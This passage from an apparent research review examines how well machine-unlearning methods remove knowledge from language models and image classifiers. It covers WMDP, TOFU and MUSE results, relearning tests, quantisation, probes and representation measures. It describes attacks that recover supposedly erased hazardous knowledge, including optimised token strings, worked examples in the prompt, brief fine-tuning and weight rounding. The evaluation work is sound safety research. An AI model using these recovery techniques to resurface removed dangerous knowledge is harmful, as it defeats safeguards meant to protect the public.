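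*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) raises the related difficulty that a model that seems to have lost a fact can still infer it from correlated facts, including those it holds with little confidence. If the model retains the location of Lena Marwick's primary school, for example, it has a good clue to her birthplace. A retrained reference with the same clue would draw the same conclusion, so this inference breaks a promise to remove the knowledge but not a promise to remove the influence of her biography.

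In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) test unlearning on text that someone could derive from the forget set, rather than on questions. They fine-tuned a Llama model on 12 fantasy novels, then used NPO to unlearn one that had come out after the model's pretraining. They measured the removal on fan fiction about that novel. The further a fan-fiction sentence was from the novel in the model's internal representation, the less forgotten it appeared.

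They then built such derived text automatically. Their procedure trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, looks for sentences that become more probable as a result, and rewords them to be less like the original text. Across three models, three forget sets, two methods and seven measures, the score on the derived text differed from the score on the forget set by more than half a standard deviation in 61.1% of cases. The derived text usually looked less forgotten.

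Jia and colleagues chose these sentences to be hard cases, so 61.1% doesn't estimate how often unlearning fails on ordinary related text. Without a retrained reference model, they also can't say how well a model trained without the novel would predict its fan fiction. Their result shows that a score on the forget set can't replace a test of the knowledge the model learned from it.

### Related questions and optimised prompts

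In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) extended WMDP with attempts to extract the hazardous knowledge and with harmless questions similar to the hazardous ones in subject and difficulty, 100 in biology and 100 in cybersecurity. The researchers tested five methods on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B: RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM (which trains a model to write about a subject as a novice would) and OrthoGrad (which removes the part of each unlearning update that would interfere with the retain set).

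One of the attacks places related questions, with correct answers, before the target question. In biology this mostly failed. The clear exception was ELM on Zephyr, whose accuracy rose from 26.6% to 55.8% after examples from ordinary biology exams. The original model scored about 64% with the same examples. Examples from WMDP itself raised the ELM model's accuracy only to 39.7%. One possible explanation is that hazardous examples trigger the suppression while ordinary ones avoid it, but the experiment doesn't test this.

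The failures don't show that the other methods erased anything, because the added context had stopped the models from answering questions on the subject at all. On Zephyr, SimNPO's accuracy on harmless biology questions fell from 67% to 25% when related examples came before them, and RMU's fell from 47% to about 25%. Several models also had identical accuracy on the hazardous questions, either 24.67% or 24.74%, which suggests they picked the same letter nearly every time.

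A stronger attack uses the model's gradients to search for a string of tokens that best draws out an answer when added to the prompt. This requires access to the weights. The table gives the results for biology on Llama-3-8B. The last column shows accuracy on the harmless neighbouring questions.

| Method | Hazardous questions, asked plainly | With the optimised string | Harmless neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
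| Original | 69.1% | – | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO look almost equally effective when tested with plain questions, but the optimised string brings the SimNPO model's score most of the way back to the original model's. Attacks that used only ordinary conversation usually recovered little, so a hosted model is safer than a downloadable one.

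On Llama, RMU reduced accuracy on the harmless questions to guessing level and cut accuracy on the general MMLU exam from 60% to 40%. A model that can't answer anything in the field will resist every prompt, so RMU's resistance on Llama is weak evidence of the robust erasure that Diamant and colleagues infer. The Zephyr results support RMU better, since MMLU accuracy fell by only about one point and the strongest attack raised hazardous accuracy from 31.7% to just 36.4%. Even so, accuracy on the harmless questions dropped from 98% to 47%.

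RMU leaked the most of the four methods in Gupta and colleagues' test but was the most resistant of the five in this one. The tasks differ, since TOFU covers separate facts about two people and WMDP covers a whole field, and the two groups tuned RMU separately. Its resistance on WMDP extends only to prompts, because brief fine-tuning can restore knowledge that no rewording recovered.

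## Recovering knowledge by fine-tuning or compressing the model

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which a small amount of fine-tuning undid RMU. The unlearned model answered 29.9% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. After fine-tuning on five samples from the retain set, it answered 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Five samples can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, which people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware, can restore knowledge even without training.

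### Designing a relearning test

In a relearning test, the tester briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and then questions it about the forget set again. Suppose a developer has removed a model's knowledge of Lena Marwick and 199 other novelists. The tester could fine-tune on Marwick's biography, biographies of some of the other novelists, reviews of Norwegian fiction, or cooking recipes.

When the model is fine-tuned on Marwick's own biography, only the speed of relearning is informative, and Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that no particular number of steps separates hidden knowledge from removed knowledge. If fine-tuning on recipes brings back "Bergen", the city must have come from the model, but a failure is inconclusive because a longer run or better-chosen text might have recovered it.

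The length of training can also distort a comparison. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, found that training on text closer in topic to the forget set revives more of the forgotten knowledge. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues noticed that BLUR trained for one pass over sets of different sizes, so the larger sets gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single score could miss the peak. They gave every set the same number of steps, tested the model after each step and kept the highest score. Most of the advantage of related text then disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, "Lorem ipsum" filler revived about as much knowledge as descriptions of the characters. The highest of many scores is partly due to chance, so any control model needs to be scored the same way.

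### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger introduced a test that allows longer training without giving the model the answers. The developer makes the model unlearn a set of independent facts. The tester then fine-tunes it on some of them, called T, and tests it on the rest, called V. Suppose the model unlearns the birthplaces of 200 novelists, including Marwick, who comes from Bergen. If the birthplaces of 160 others reveal nothing about hers, fine-tuning on those 160 can't teach the model that she comes from Bergen. But it can undo a general tendency to withhold birthplaces, and because the same unlearning run hid all 200, the model may again be able to give Marwick's.

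Behind the design is a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is *mutual information*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the unlearned weights should have come out the same, apart from the randomness of training.

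Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Three of their datasets cover things the model learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, subjects from the MMLU exam, and WMDP questions with little overlap between them. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences, then retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions, using 628 for T and 157 for V. They used only unlearning settings that cost at most 5% of the accuracy on retained material. Their measure is

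recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

All three methods had recovery rates of at least 88% on the pretraining facts. The original model went through the same training, so practice with the question format should help both it and the unlearned model.

The ratio makes recovery look somewhat larger than it is, because guessing among four options already scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of 42%. A model with a recovery rate of 88% would have an accuracy of 52.8%, and would have regained 79% of the original's margin over guessing.

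A fourth dataset consists of random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. They could therefore also take a model that had never learned any of these birth years and train it on T. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%, slightly above guessing. But the margin of error was up to 5.5 points and they kept the best of several runs, so training on T taught the model little or nothing about V.

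On these birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. If so, TOFU and other benchmarks that teach their facts by fine-tuning will overstate how well a method removes pretraining knowledge. One weakness of the contrast is that the never-taught control exists only for the dataset where recovery mostly failed. For the other three, the claim that T doesn't help with V rests on how the researchers chose the questions.

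The test could also miss knowledge if unlearning hid each fact by a separate change, since restoring one fact would then not restore the others. To approximate this case, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then trained only the second half to make it forget some of the birthdays and keep the rest. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell from 98% to 35%, and training on T brought it back to 83%. The design doesn't work for an ability such as coding, which is hard to split into independent facts.

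### When forgetting is reversible

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, define forgetting as reversible or irreversible by what is still missing after relearning:

remaining loss = original accuracy on the forget set − accuracy after relearning

Forgetting is *reversible* if this loss is close to zero and *irreversible* if it is large. It is *catastrophic* if unlearning also badly damages performance on retained material. The goal is irreversible forgetting that isn't catastrophic. The definitions have no numerical cut-offs, which Xu and colleagues say are hard to set because they depend on the method and the task.

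They tested six methods, which were gradient ascent alone, gradient ascent with a retain loss, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, NPO alone, NPO with a KL penalty, and training on random labels. They ran all six on Yi-6B, using arXiv abstracts and GitHub code as the forget data. They also ran gradient ascent, NPO and random labels on Qwen-2.5-7B, using mathematics problems. Some runs handled a single deletion request and others as many as 100 in sequence. The relearning data was never larger than the forget set.

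On Yi-6B, gradient ascent with one unlearning request and the lowest learning rate tested, 3 × 10⁻⁶, cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to 65.4%. One pass of fine-tuning on that set raised it to 76.6%, recovering 83% of the loss. Xu and colleagues class this as reversible and non-catastrophic, although accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 54.0%, so the unlearning was hardly selective.

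After 100 requests, the result depended on the learning rate. The table shows gradient ascent on Yi-6B, with relearning on all the forget data.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | Retain accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | Internal shift before and after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6, then 2.1 |
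| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5, then 1.4 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2, then 104.6 |

At the highest rate, relearning restored neither the forget data nor the model's other abilities. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.6% to zero and stayed there. A tester who looked only at the forget set would count this ruined model as the most durable removal in the table. Membership inference was also misleading. Its score rose from 26.1 to 74.5 after relearning, above the original 70.9, although the model could still do almost nothing.

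On Qwen, gradient ascent with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ reduced GSM8K accuracy from 80.1% to zero after either six or 100 unlearning requests. Relearning restored accuracy to 77.8% in the model that had undergone six requests but left it at zero in the model that had undergone 100.

The internal shift in the table is the *mean PCA distance*. For each layer, Xu and colleagues find the two directions along which the original model's hidden states vary most, measure how far the average state moves along them after unlearning, and average the result over all layers. They also measure how much each layer's main direction changes, how similar the hidden states remain overall, and how much each weight's effect on the loss (its *Fisher information*) changes. All four measures showed small changes in the runs that recovered and large changes in those that didn't. A large shift is therefore a warning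 of permanent damage before anyone runs the relearning, but how large it must be differs between models. In another run, Yi-6B recovered fully from a shift of 31.7, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed near zero after one of 33.9.

Recovery also depended on the kind of text used for relearning. In that other run, 100 requests at a rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ had reduced forget accuracy to zero. The table shows how far different texts restored it.

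| Amount of text, relative to the forget set | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Fine-tuning on text unrelated to the forget data restored most of the original 78.9% accuracy. Some of this recovery may reflect general ability rather than retained abstracts and programs, because a working model can predict much of a scientific abstract it has never seen. Xu and colleagues did not put a model retrained without the forget data through the same fine-tuning, so their results can't separate general ability from retained knowledge. In some runs that fine-tuned on the forget set itself, accuracy reached 83.8%, about five points above the original model's. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had improved the model's internal representation,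 but the fine-tuning may have taught the model the same text a second time.

They found one case that came close to the goal, using gradient difference restricted to the most influential weights. Unlearning cut forget accuracy from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%, but retain accuracy had also dropped substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They call the forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is reasonable because the relearning data included none of the forget set, and in their main experiments a tenth of that set was enough to restore performance.

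### Why harmless text revives forgotten facts

If the topic of the relearning text matters little, the form of its sentences might explain why some texts work better than others. Yoon and colleagues tested this by removing ten TOFU authors from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and then trying to recover the authors' full names. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded much like the forgotten questions.

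To measure the similarity of two sentences, they counted the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − number of edits ÷ length of the longer sentence

On average, the name questions about other authors scored 0.45 against the forgotten questions, and the different questions about the same authors scored 0.23. The name questions consistently recovered more of the forgotten names, even though they never mention the people whose names returned. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on them recovered names, while the questions about the forgotten authors recovered none, despite often containing the author's name. The test counted only exact full names, so lucky guesses are an unlikely explanation.

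The result was similar for NPO and for a third method, SCRUB, which suppressed the names fastest and then lost all of its effect. Yoon and colleagues found that training on the similar questions moved the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten ones. Plausibly, unlearning on many questions of one form partly teaches the model to stop answering questions of that form. Training it to answer such questions about other people would then undo this and bring back the old answers. Training on where other novelists were born might therefore restore "Bergen" sooner than training on reviews of Marwick's books. This would also help explain why Deeb and Roger's multiple-choice training worked so well across unrelated facts.

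The cause may be broader than syntax. The effective questions shared their sentence structure with the forgotten ones, but they also asked for the same kind of fact, and this experiment doesn't separate the two.

### Rounding the weights

Models usually store each weight with 16 or 32 bits. *Quantisation* rounds the weights to a much smaller set of values, 256 with 8 bits or 16 with 4 bits. Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, write the rounding as

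Q(w) = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ)

where Δ is the distance between neighbouring values. Rounding cancels an unlearning update if the old and the new weight round to the same value.

Suppose a weight is 0.42 in the original model and 0.44 after unlearning. Quantizing to 4 bits with a step of 0.1 rounds both values to 0.4, which erases the update. Quantizing to 8 bits over the same range uses a step of 0.00625, so the values become about 0.419 and 0.438, and nearly all of the update survives.

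Rounding doesn't cancel every small update. If unlearning had moved the weight from 0.42 to 0.46, rounding to the nearest 0.1 would have increased the change from 0.04 to 0.1. When weights are spread evenly between rounding points 0.1 apart, a change of 0.02 moves about one weight in five to a new rounded value. The other four round to the same values as in the original model. Ranjan and colleagues explain that if this happens to most of the changed weights, the compressed model can behave more like the compressed original, and some of the forgotten knowledge may return.

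Developers often keep updates small, using low learning rates and a loss on retained data to protect utility. This makes the removal more fragile, because larger changes withstand rounding better. But a removal that survives compression may still fail a relearning test. Xu and colleagues applied 4-bit rounding to the Yi-6B model whose forget accuracy had dropped to zero, and it stayed at zero. Rephrased questions, a jailbreak prompt and worked examples also recovered almost nothing, but relearning brought accuracy back to 78.2%.

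### Could the test be teaching the answers?

Feng and colleagues object that an evaluation can put information into a model and then count it as recovered. To show this, they wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so its training data couldn't have included these authors. Its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly. The questions must share patterns that carry over from one to another, perhaps in how the wrong options differ from the right one. An unlearned model that improves after the same training may have learned the pattern without recovering any facts.

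Whether fine-tuning appears to recover knowledge also depends on the answer format. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned models that had unlearned WMDP's biology material with NPO or RMU. Accuracy tended to return to its original level when they checked which letter, A to D, the model gave the highest probability, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, particularly for NPO. Recovery also took fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data, so a failed attempt to recover knowledge may only mean that the tester chose the wrong format.

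They extend the objection to optimised prompts. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits, and about 1,430 bits would be enough to specify the correct options for 55% of 1,300 four-choice questions. The string therefore has room for the answers, but this doesn't show that it contains them. Łucki and colleagues had optimised their strings on fewer than ten questions, which couldn't have supplied the answers to all the others. Feng and colleagues also optimised a string on a small Llama model that had memorised the test, then gave it to the ordinary version of that model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They interpret this as knowledge injected by the string. The string might also have helped the model use what it already knew, and testing a string optimised on a model that hadn't memorised the test would help settle this.

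The best way to answer the objection is to compare the unlearned model with the retrained reference. Suppose both score 30%, and after the same fine-tuning the unlearned model scores 70% and the reference 45%. The reference's 15-point gain comes from answers or patterns learned during fine-tuning, so only the remaining 25 points of the unlearned model's gain are evidence of hidden knowledge. TOFU has such reference models, and Deeb and Roger's 31.2% comes from the same kind of control. Where no reference exists, testers can use as little relearning data as possible, choose facts that don't predict one another, and score answers in several formats. Feng and colleagues recommend a fixed limit on how much information a test may inject. Their objection mostly doesn't apply to quantisation, because rounding uses no training text.

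### Telling resistance from collapse

A low score after relearning can mean that the knowledge is gone, that the model is ruined, or that unlearning never changed anything and there was nothing to restore. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, separate these cases by measuring where an update had its effect. They use three kinds of text: the forget set, related material the model should keep, and general text such as Wikipedia articles. For each kind, they average the squared gradient of the loss for every weight, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. The lists of averages before and after unlearning, F and F′, give

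shift = ‖F′ − F‖ ÷ ‖F‖

TRIAGE then assigns each unlearned model to one of four classes:

- *No-op*: the shift is below 1.5% on all three kinds of text.
- *Globally destructive*: the shift on general text is above 1% and at least three-quarters as large as the bigger of the other two.
- *Partially localised*: the shift is larger on the forget set than on related material.
- *Collateral dominant*: the shift on related material is at least as large as on the forget set.

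Ataee and Triantafillou ran the same relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned WMDP. They based the threshold of three-quarters on a gap in their WMDP results, so it may not suit other data. The table combines the two middle classes.

| Class | Methods | Shift on forget set | Shift on general text | Forget accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | 0.03–0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
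| Partially localised or collateral dominant | RMU, Adaptive RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Globally destructive | Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 points |

Every model that changed substantially without collapsing regained some of what it had lost, with RMU recovering 27.4 points. The models in the top and bottom rows would look equally resistant if ranked by recovery alone, but those in the top row had never lost their hazardous knowledge, and those in the bottom row had lost their general abilities along with it.

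Ordinary accuracy scores would have exposed the same two false successes. The no-op models still answered the WMDP questions about as well as before, and the destructive ones also failed general questions. TRIAGE's extra information is about related material, where it disagrees with the accuracy scores. Across 12 methods, how much an update favoured the forget set over related material was almost uncorrelated with the same comparison made in accuracy (r = −0.13).

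Among the eight models that hadn't collapsed, those with a larger shift on the forget set tended to recover more (r = 0.76). Three of the eight are no-op models with almost no shift and almost no recovery, which probably accounts for much of that correlation. The number of points a model regains also depends on how many it lost. DPO had cut accuracy on the forget set by only 9.3% in relative terms, compared with 48.4% for RMU, so it had much less to regain. Dividing the points regained by the points lost would make the methods easier to compare.

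## What remains inside the model after unlearning

Relearning and compression expose hidden knowledge by changing the weights. Someone who can read a model's hidden states can look for features tied to the forget set without changing the weights. *Feature persistence* means that such a feature remains after unlearning. A model that never saw the forget set can have the same feature, so persistence alone doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

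### A fresh probe on frozen features

In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) used several methods to make image classifiers forget whole classes, such as aeroplanes, then tested whether information about those classes remained. The lower layers of such a classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer, called the *head*, turns those features into a score for each class. After unlearning, they froze the lower layers and replaced the head with a new one trained on all the classes, including the forgotten ones. If the new head recognises aeroplanes, the frozen features still distinguish them from other classes.

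The table shows accuracy on the forgotten classes. The methods are training on random labels, SalUn (which also trains on random labels but changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set), SCRUB and a form of gradient difference.

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 of 10 classes forgotten: own head | Same, fresh head | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 of 200 classes forgotten: fresh head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 66.1% |
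| Retrained reference | 0.0% | 77.4% | 30.4% |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 57.8% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 92.6% | 56.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 74.8% | 56.9% |
| Gradient difference | 0.0% | 67.1% | 54.7% |

After training on random labels, the network's own classification head never identified the forgotten class correctly, but a newly trained head identified it almost as accurately as the original model had. In a run where the forgotten class was aeroplanes, the accuracy of the network's own head on that class fell to zero within the first few updates, while the new head's accuracy barely changed.

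The reference model was retrained without the forgotten class, yet on CIFAR-10 a new classification head still recognised that class 77.4% of the time. Features learned from birds, ships and cars evidently also help to separate aeroplanes. With one class of CIFAR-100 removed, the reference scored 85.2%, above the original model's 75.0%. A high probe score therefore doesn't show that unlearning failed. As in a relearning test, the useful measure is how far the unlearned model scores above the reference. On CIFAR-10, that gap is 15 points for random labels and negative for SCRUB and gradient difference. On Tiny-ImageNet, it is 24 to 27 points for all four methods, which is much better evidence of persistence.

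The reference's score also depends on the set-up. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) used the same dataset and type of network, but its reference scored only 45.1%. Four unlearned models scored between 70.2% and 83.4%, and the original scored 98.2%. Testers therefore have to train and score the probes identically for the unlearned model and the reference, rather than take a reference score from another study. Yong and colleagues regard linear probing as a useful sanity check but not a full test of whether a model matches a retrained one.

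### How the last layer can hide a feature

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two heads to *neural collapse*, a pattern that classifiers tend towards late in training. Each class's image features cluster around their average, the class averages spread out at equal angles, and the head's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's average. The score for "aeroplane" is the dot product of the aeroplane weight vector and the image's features, so it is high for images of aeroplanes.

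Gao and colleagues prove that if unlearning leaves the features unchanged, gradient difference turns the aeroplane vector until it points directly away from the average of the aeroplane features. This makes the angle between an aeroplane's features and that vector as large as possible, so a head that picks the class with the smallest angle never picks "aeroplane" for them. The vectors for the other classes need only small changes. They found much the same in trained networks, where the forgotten class's vector moved out of line with its average and the other vectors mostly stayed in line with theirs.

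If this is what happens, changing the head alone should be enough. When Gao and colleagues trained only the head on random labels, accuracy was 0.0% on the forgotten class and 93.4% on the others. Training the whole network gave 92.9% on the others. The model with the retrained head passes the usual tests of unlearning even though its features are identical to the original model's.

They then fixed each class's weight vector to its average, so that a method can forget a class only by changing the features. With UNSIR, a method that damages the network with noise and then repairs it, the fresh head's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.3% to 31.2%. The reference scored 77.4%, so UNSIR over-forgets by that standard. With random labels, however, the network's own head still recognised 80.7% of the forgotten images.

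For language models, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues give a mathematical account of the same gap in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (September 2026), a different work from the 2025 paper of that name about correlated facts. Let S be the secret, such as Marwick's birthplace, C the text so far, R the last hidden state and Z the next token. Pick a direction v in the hidden state. The position of R along v is

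μ_S + ζ

where μ_S is the average position for a given secret and ζ is the remaining fluctuation, with variance τ². Let ε measure how much a step of length one along v changes the token scores relative to one another. A shift that raises every score equally doesn't count, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The two bounds are

I(S; R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ_S) ÷ τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² × variance of μ_S

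The lower bound is the least information the hidden state contains about the secret, and the upper bound is the most the next token can provide once the text so far is known. N is the *entropy power*, which equals the variance if μ_S is normally distributed. In that case, with a variance of 9, a τ² of 1 and an ε of 0.01, the hidden state contains at least 1.15 nats (1.7 bits) of information about the secret, while the next token provides at most 0.0009 nats. Unlearning can reduce ε to zero by changing only the output layer, which leaves the information in R unchanged.

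The proof assumes that ζ is Gaussian, and that ζ and everything at right angles to v are independent of both the text and the secret. An ordinary model computes its hidden state deterministically from the text, so it can't satisfy this assumption, and the theorem describes an idealised, noisy model. The lower bound also requires μ_S to vary continuously. If the secret is drawn from a finite list of cities, the entropy power is zero and the bound is trivial.

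The basic point does not depend on the theorem. If the hidden state is at +3 along v for Bergen and −3 for Oslo, with τ = 1, someone who reads the state can tell the two cities apart 99.9% of the time, even if the output layer ignores v. This shows only that a fact can remain hidden in a model this way. Experiments are needed to determine whether unlearning has this effect.

Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore trained probes, one per layer, that write out answers instead of choosing among classes. They started each probe as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer, trained it on frozen hidden states using 80% of the forget-set questions, and tested it on the other 20%. On a MUSE news question about when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, a model trained with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 gave the correct answer, 2005.

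Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the probes that write answers usually recovered more information than the models gave in their own answers. They recovered more from the RMU model than from the SimNPO or NPO models, even though earlier linear probes had found little in the RMU model's hidden states. The RMU model also had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP's biology questions (31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO).

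However, these comparisons include the original model but no reference model retrained without the forget set. The probes were also trained on the forget set, while the models' own output layers had been trained to avoid it. Some of the gap could therefore come from what the probes learned in training, a problem Feng and colleagues warned about in relearning tests. Adding a retrained model to the comparisons would take little work, since TOFU's reference models are already published.

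Removing the leftover information and seeing what changes is a better test of whether it matters. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes PARS, which adds probes to NPO's training and changes the weights so that even a well-trained probe fails. On MUSE's news articles, 75 steps of relearning brought the score for reproducing the text to 26.8 after PARS and 41.5 after NPO, and the score for answering questions to 45.3 after PARS and 50.1 after NPO. On TOFU, both methods ended at 20.4. Hidden-state information seems to make relearning easier in some cases, but the evidence is limited to two benchmarks.

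### Activation fragmentation

A probe needs labelled examples and training of its own. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a test that needs neither, and that doesn't ask the model to write anything. Their idea is that a model which knows a subject represents it consistently from one question to the next. To measure this, they:

1. Take a question about Harry Potter together with its answer, and make an anonymised copy in which Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden, Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy, and so on.
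2. Run both texts through the model and average the hidden states over all tokens at one layer.
3. Subtract the anonymised average from the original one. This cancels most of what the two texts share, such as grammar, and leaves a difference vector.
4. Repeat this for about 100 questions, split the difference vectors into ten batches, and find the average direction of each batch.

If the ten directions agree, the differences cluster tightly. If they scatter, the activity is *fragmented*. One of the scores is

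fragmentation = 2 − 2 × average cosine between two batch directions

which is 0 when all the directions are the same and 2 when they are at right angles on average.

Peleg and colleagues compared 96 questions on Harry Potter with 100 on TOFU's invented authors, using ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. None of the models had been trained on TOFU. At the best layer, the fragmentation score was lower for Harry Potter in all ten models, by 1.20 on average. At layer 18 of Llama-2-13B, for example, it was 0.41 for Harry Potter and 1.44 for TOFU.

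The size of this separation depends heavily on the layer. When Peleg and colleagues chose the layer that separated the two sets best, the separation was 18.9 times the typical variation between models. At a fixed layer four-fifths of the way through the network, in nine models, it was 3.0 times that variation. In another run on nine models, it was 0.74 times and not statistically significant.

The two sets of questions differ in how often names repeat, as well as in whether the model knows the answers. The Harry Potter questions repeat the same few names, so the same substitutions recur and would push the differences in similar directions even in a model with no knowledge of Harry Potter. The TOFU questions cover many authors, each with a different name to replace. Tests on Star Wars and on further Harry Potter questions gave similar results, but they have the same weakness. Questions about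 a single invented novel with a recurring cast would be a fairer comparison.

Peleg and colleagues next asked whether fragmentation predicts how much can be recovered after unlearning. They applied gradient ascent, DPO, NPO, NPO with a KL penalty, and RMU to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare as the subjects. That gave 44 or 45 usable runs, on which they tried four attacks. The result depended on the attack:

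| Attack | Measure | Rank correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | Fragmentation score | −0.51 |
| Optimised string of tokens | Spread of the raw hidden states | +0.45 |
| Steering (adding a difference vector to the hidden state) | Spread of the difference vectors | +0.48 |
| Membership inference | None significant | – |

More scattered activity went with less recovery from worked examples but more recovery from the optimised string and steering. Peleg and colleagues suggest that worked examples need one coherent direction to revive, while the other two attacks can exploit many, but they have not tested this. The opposite correlations also come from different measures. The fragmentation score had almost no correlation with recovery from the optimised string (−0.06) or steering (0.00), so a developer can't use one number to predict recovery under all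 three attacks.

Even the correlation for worked examples, the most stable of the four, rests on very small effects. Each run used 25 questions, and the examples changed accuracy by between −12 and +8 points, or from three fewer correct answers to two more. Of the 15 runs in which the examples helped, ten were about Shakespeare. Shakespeare also had the lowest fragmentation in all three models before any unlearning, so part of the correlation may reflect the subject rather than the unlearning. For now, the measure might help researchers decide which models to attack first, but models with good scores still need to be tested with attacks.

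### Equal answers from different features

All these tests check for what unlearning failed to remove. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) compares the unlearned model's features with the reference model's in both directions, which also reveals features that the unlearned model should have but lacks. Xu and colleagues' reversibility measures show how far unlearning moved a model from the original, but not whether it moved the model towards the reference.

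Dolgova and colleagues begin with two models, an unlearned model and a reference, that give identical outputs on a set of images but have different features. They freeze the features and update each head once, on the same image, with the same step size. Suppose A and B are forgotten images of the same class, and the dot product of their features is 0.8 in the unlearned model and 0 in the reference. If the step size is 0.5 and the gradient on the correct class's score is −1, training on A raises that score for B by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 in the unlearned model and leaves it unchanged in the reference. The models now give different outputs for B, even though the update used only A.

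In general, let K be the table of feature products for every pair of images, η the step size and gᵢ the gradient of the loss on image i with respect to the model's output. Dolgova and colleagues prove that

sum over i of (squared difference in outputs after updating on image i) ÷ (η² × ‖gᵢ‖²) = sum of squared differences between K_reference and K_unlearned

The outputs therefore stay equal after every such update only if the two tables are identical. The features may still differ by a rotation, which doesn't change their products. A model that matches the reference's answers right after deletion may not match them after both models are trained further.

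### When retraining learns something new

Removing features from a model is not always enough to unlearn data, because the original model may lack features that the unlearned model should have. Dolgova and colleagues construct a case where this happens even though the forget set is an arbitrarily small share of the data.

Every example in it has a label of +1 or −1 and two clues to that label. The *shortcut* is a number that always has the label's sign. The other clue is the product of two further numbers, which has the label's sign in the retain set and the opposite sign in the forget set. Suppose the forget set is 1% of the data. The examples are scaled so that the product clue has strength 0.01 in the retain set and 0.99 in the forget set. Its total pull on training is then

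0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

In the original training, the retain set pulls the model towards the product clue and the forget set pulls it away equally hard, so the model learns only the shortcut. When the reference model is retrained without the forget set, nothing cancels the retain set's pull. The network's terms for the product grow at a rate proportional to their size, and the shortcut becomes negligible by comparison as training continues. The retrained reference therefore relies on a feature that the original model never had.

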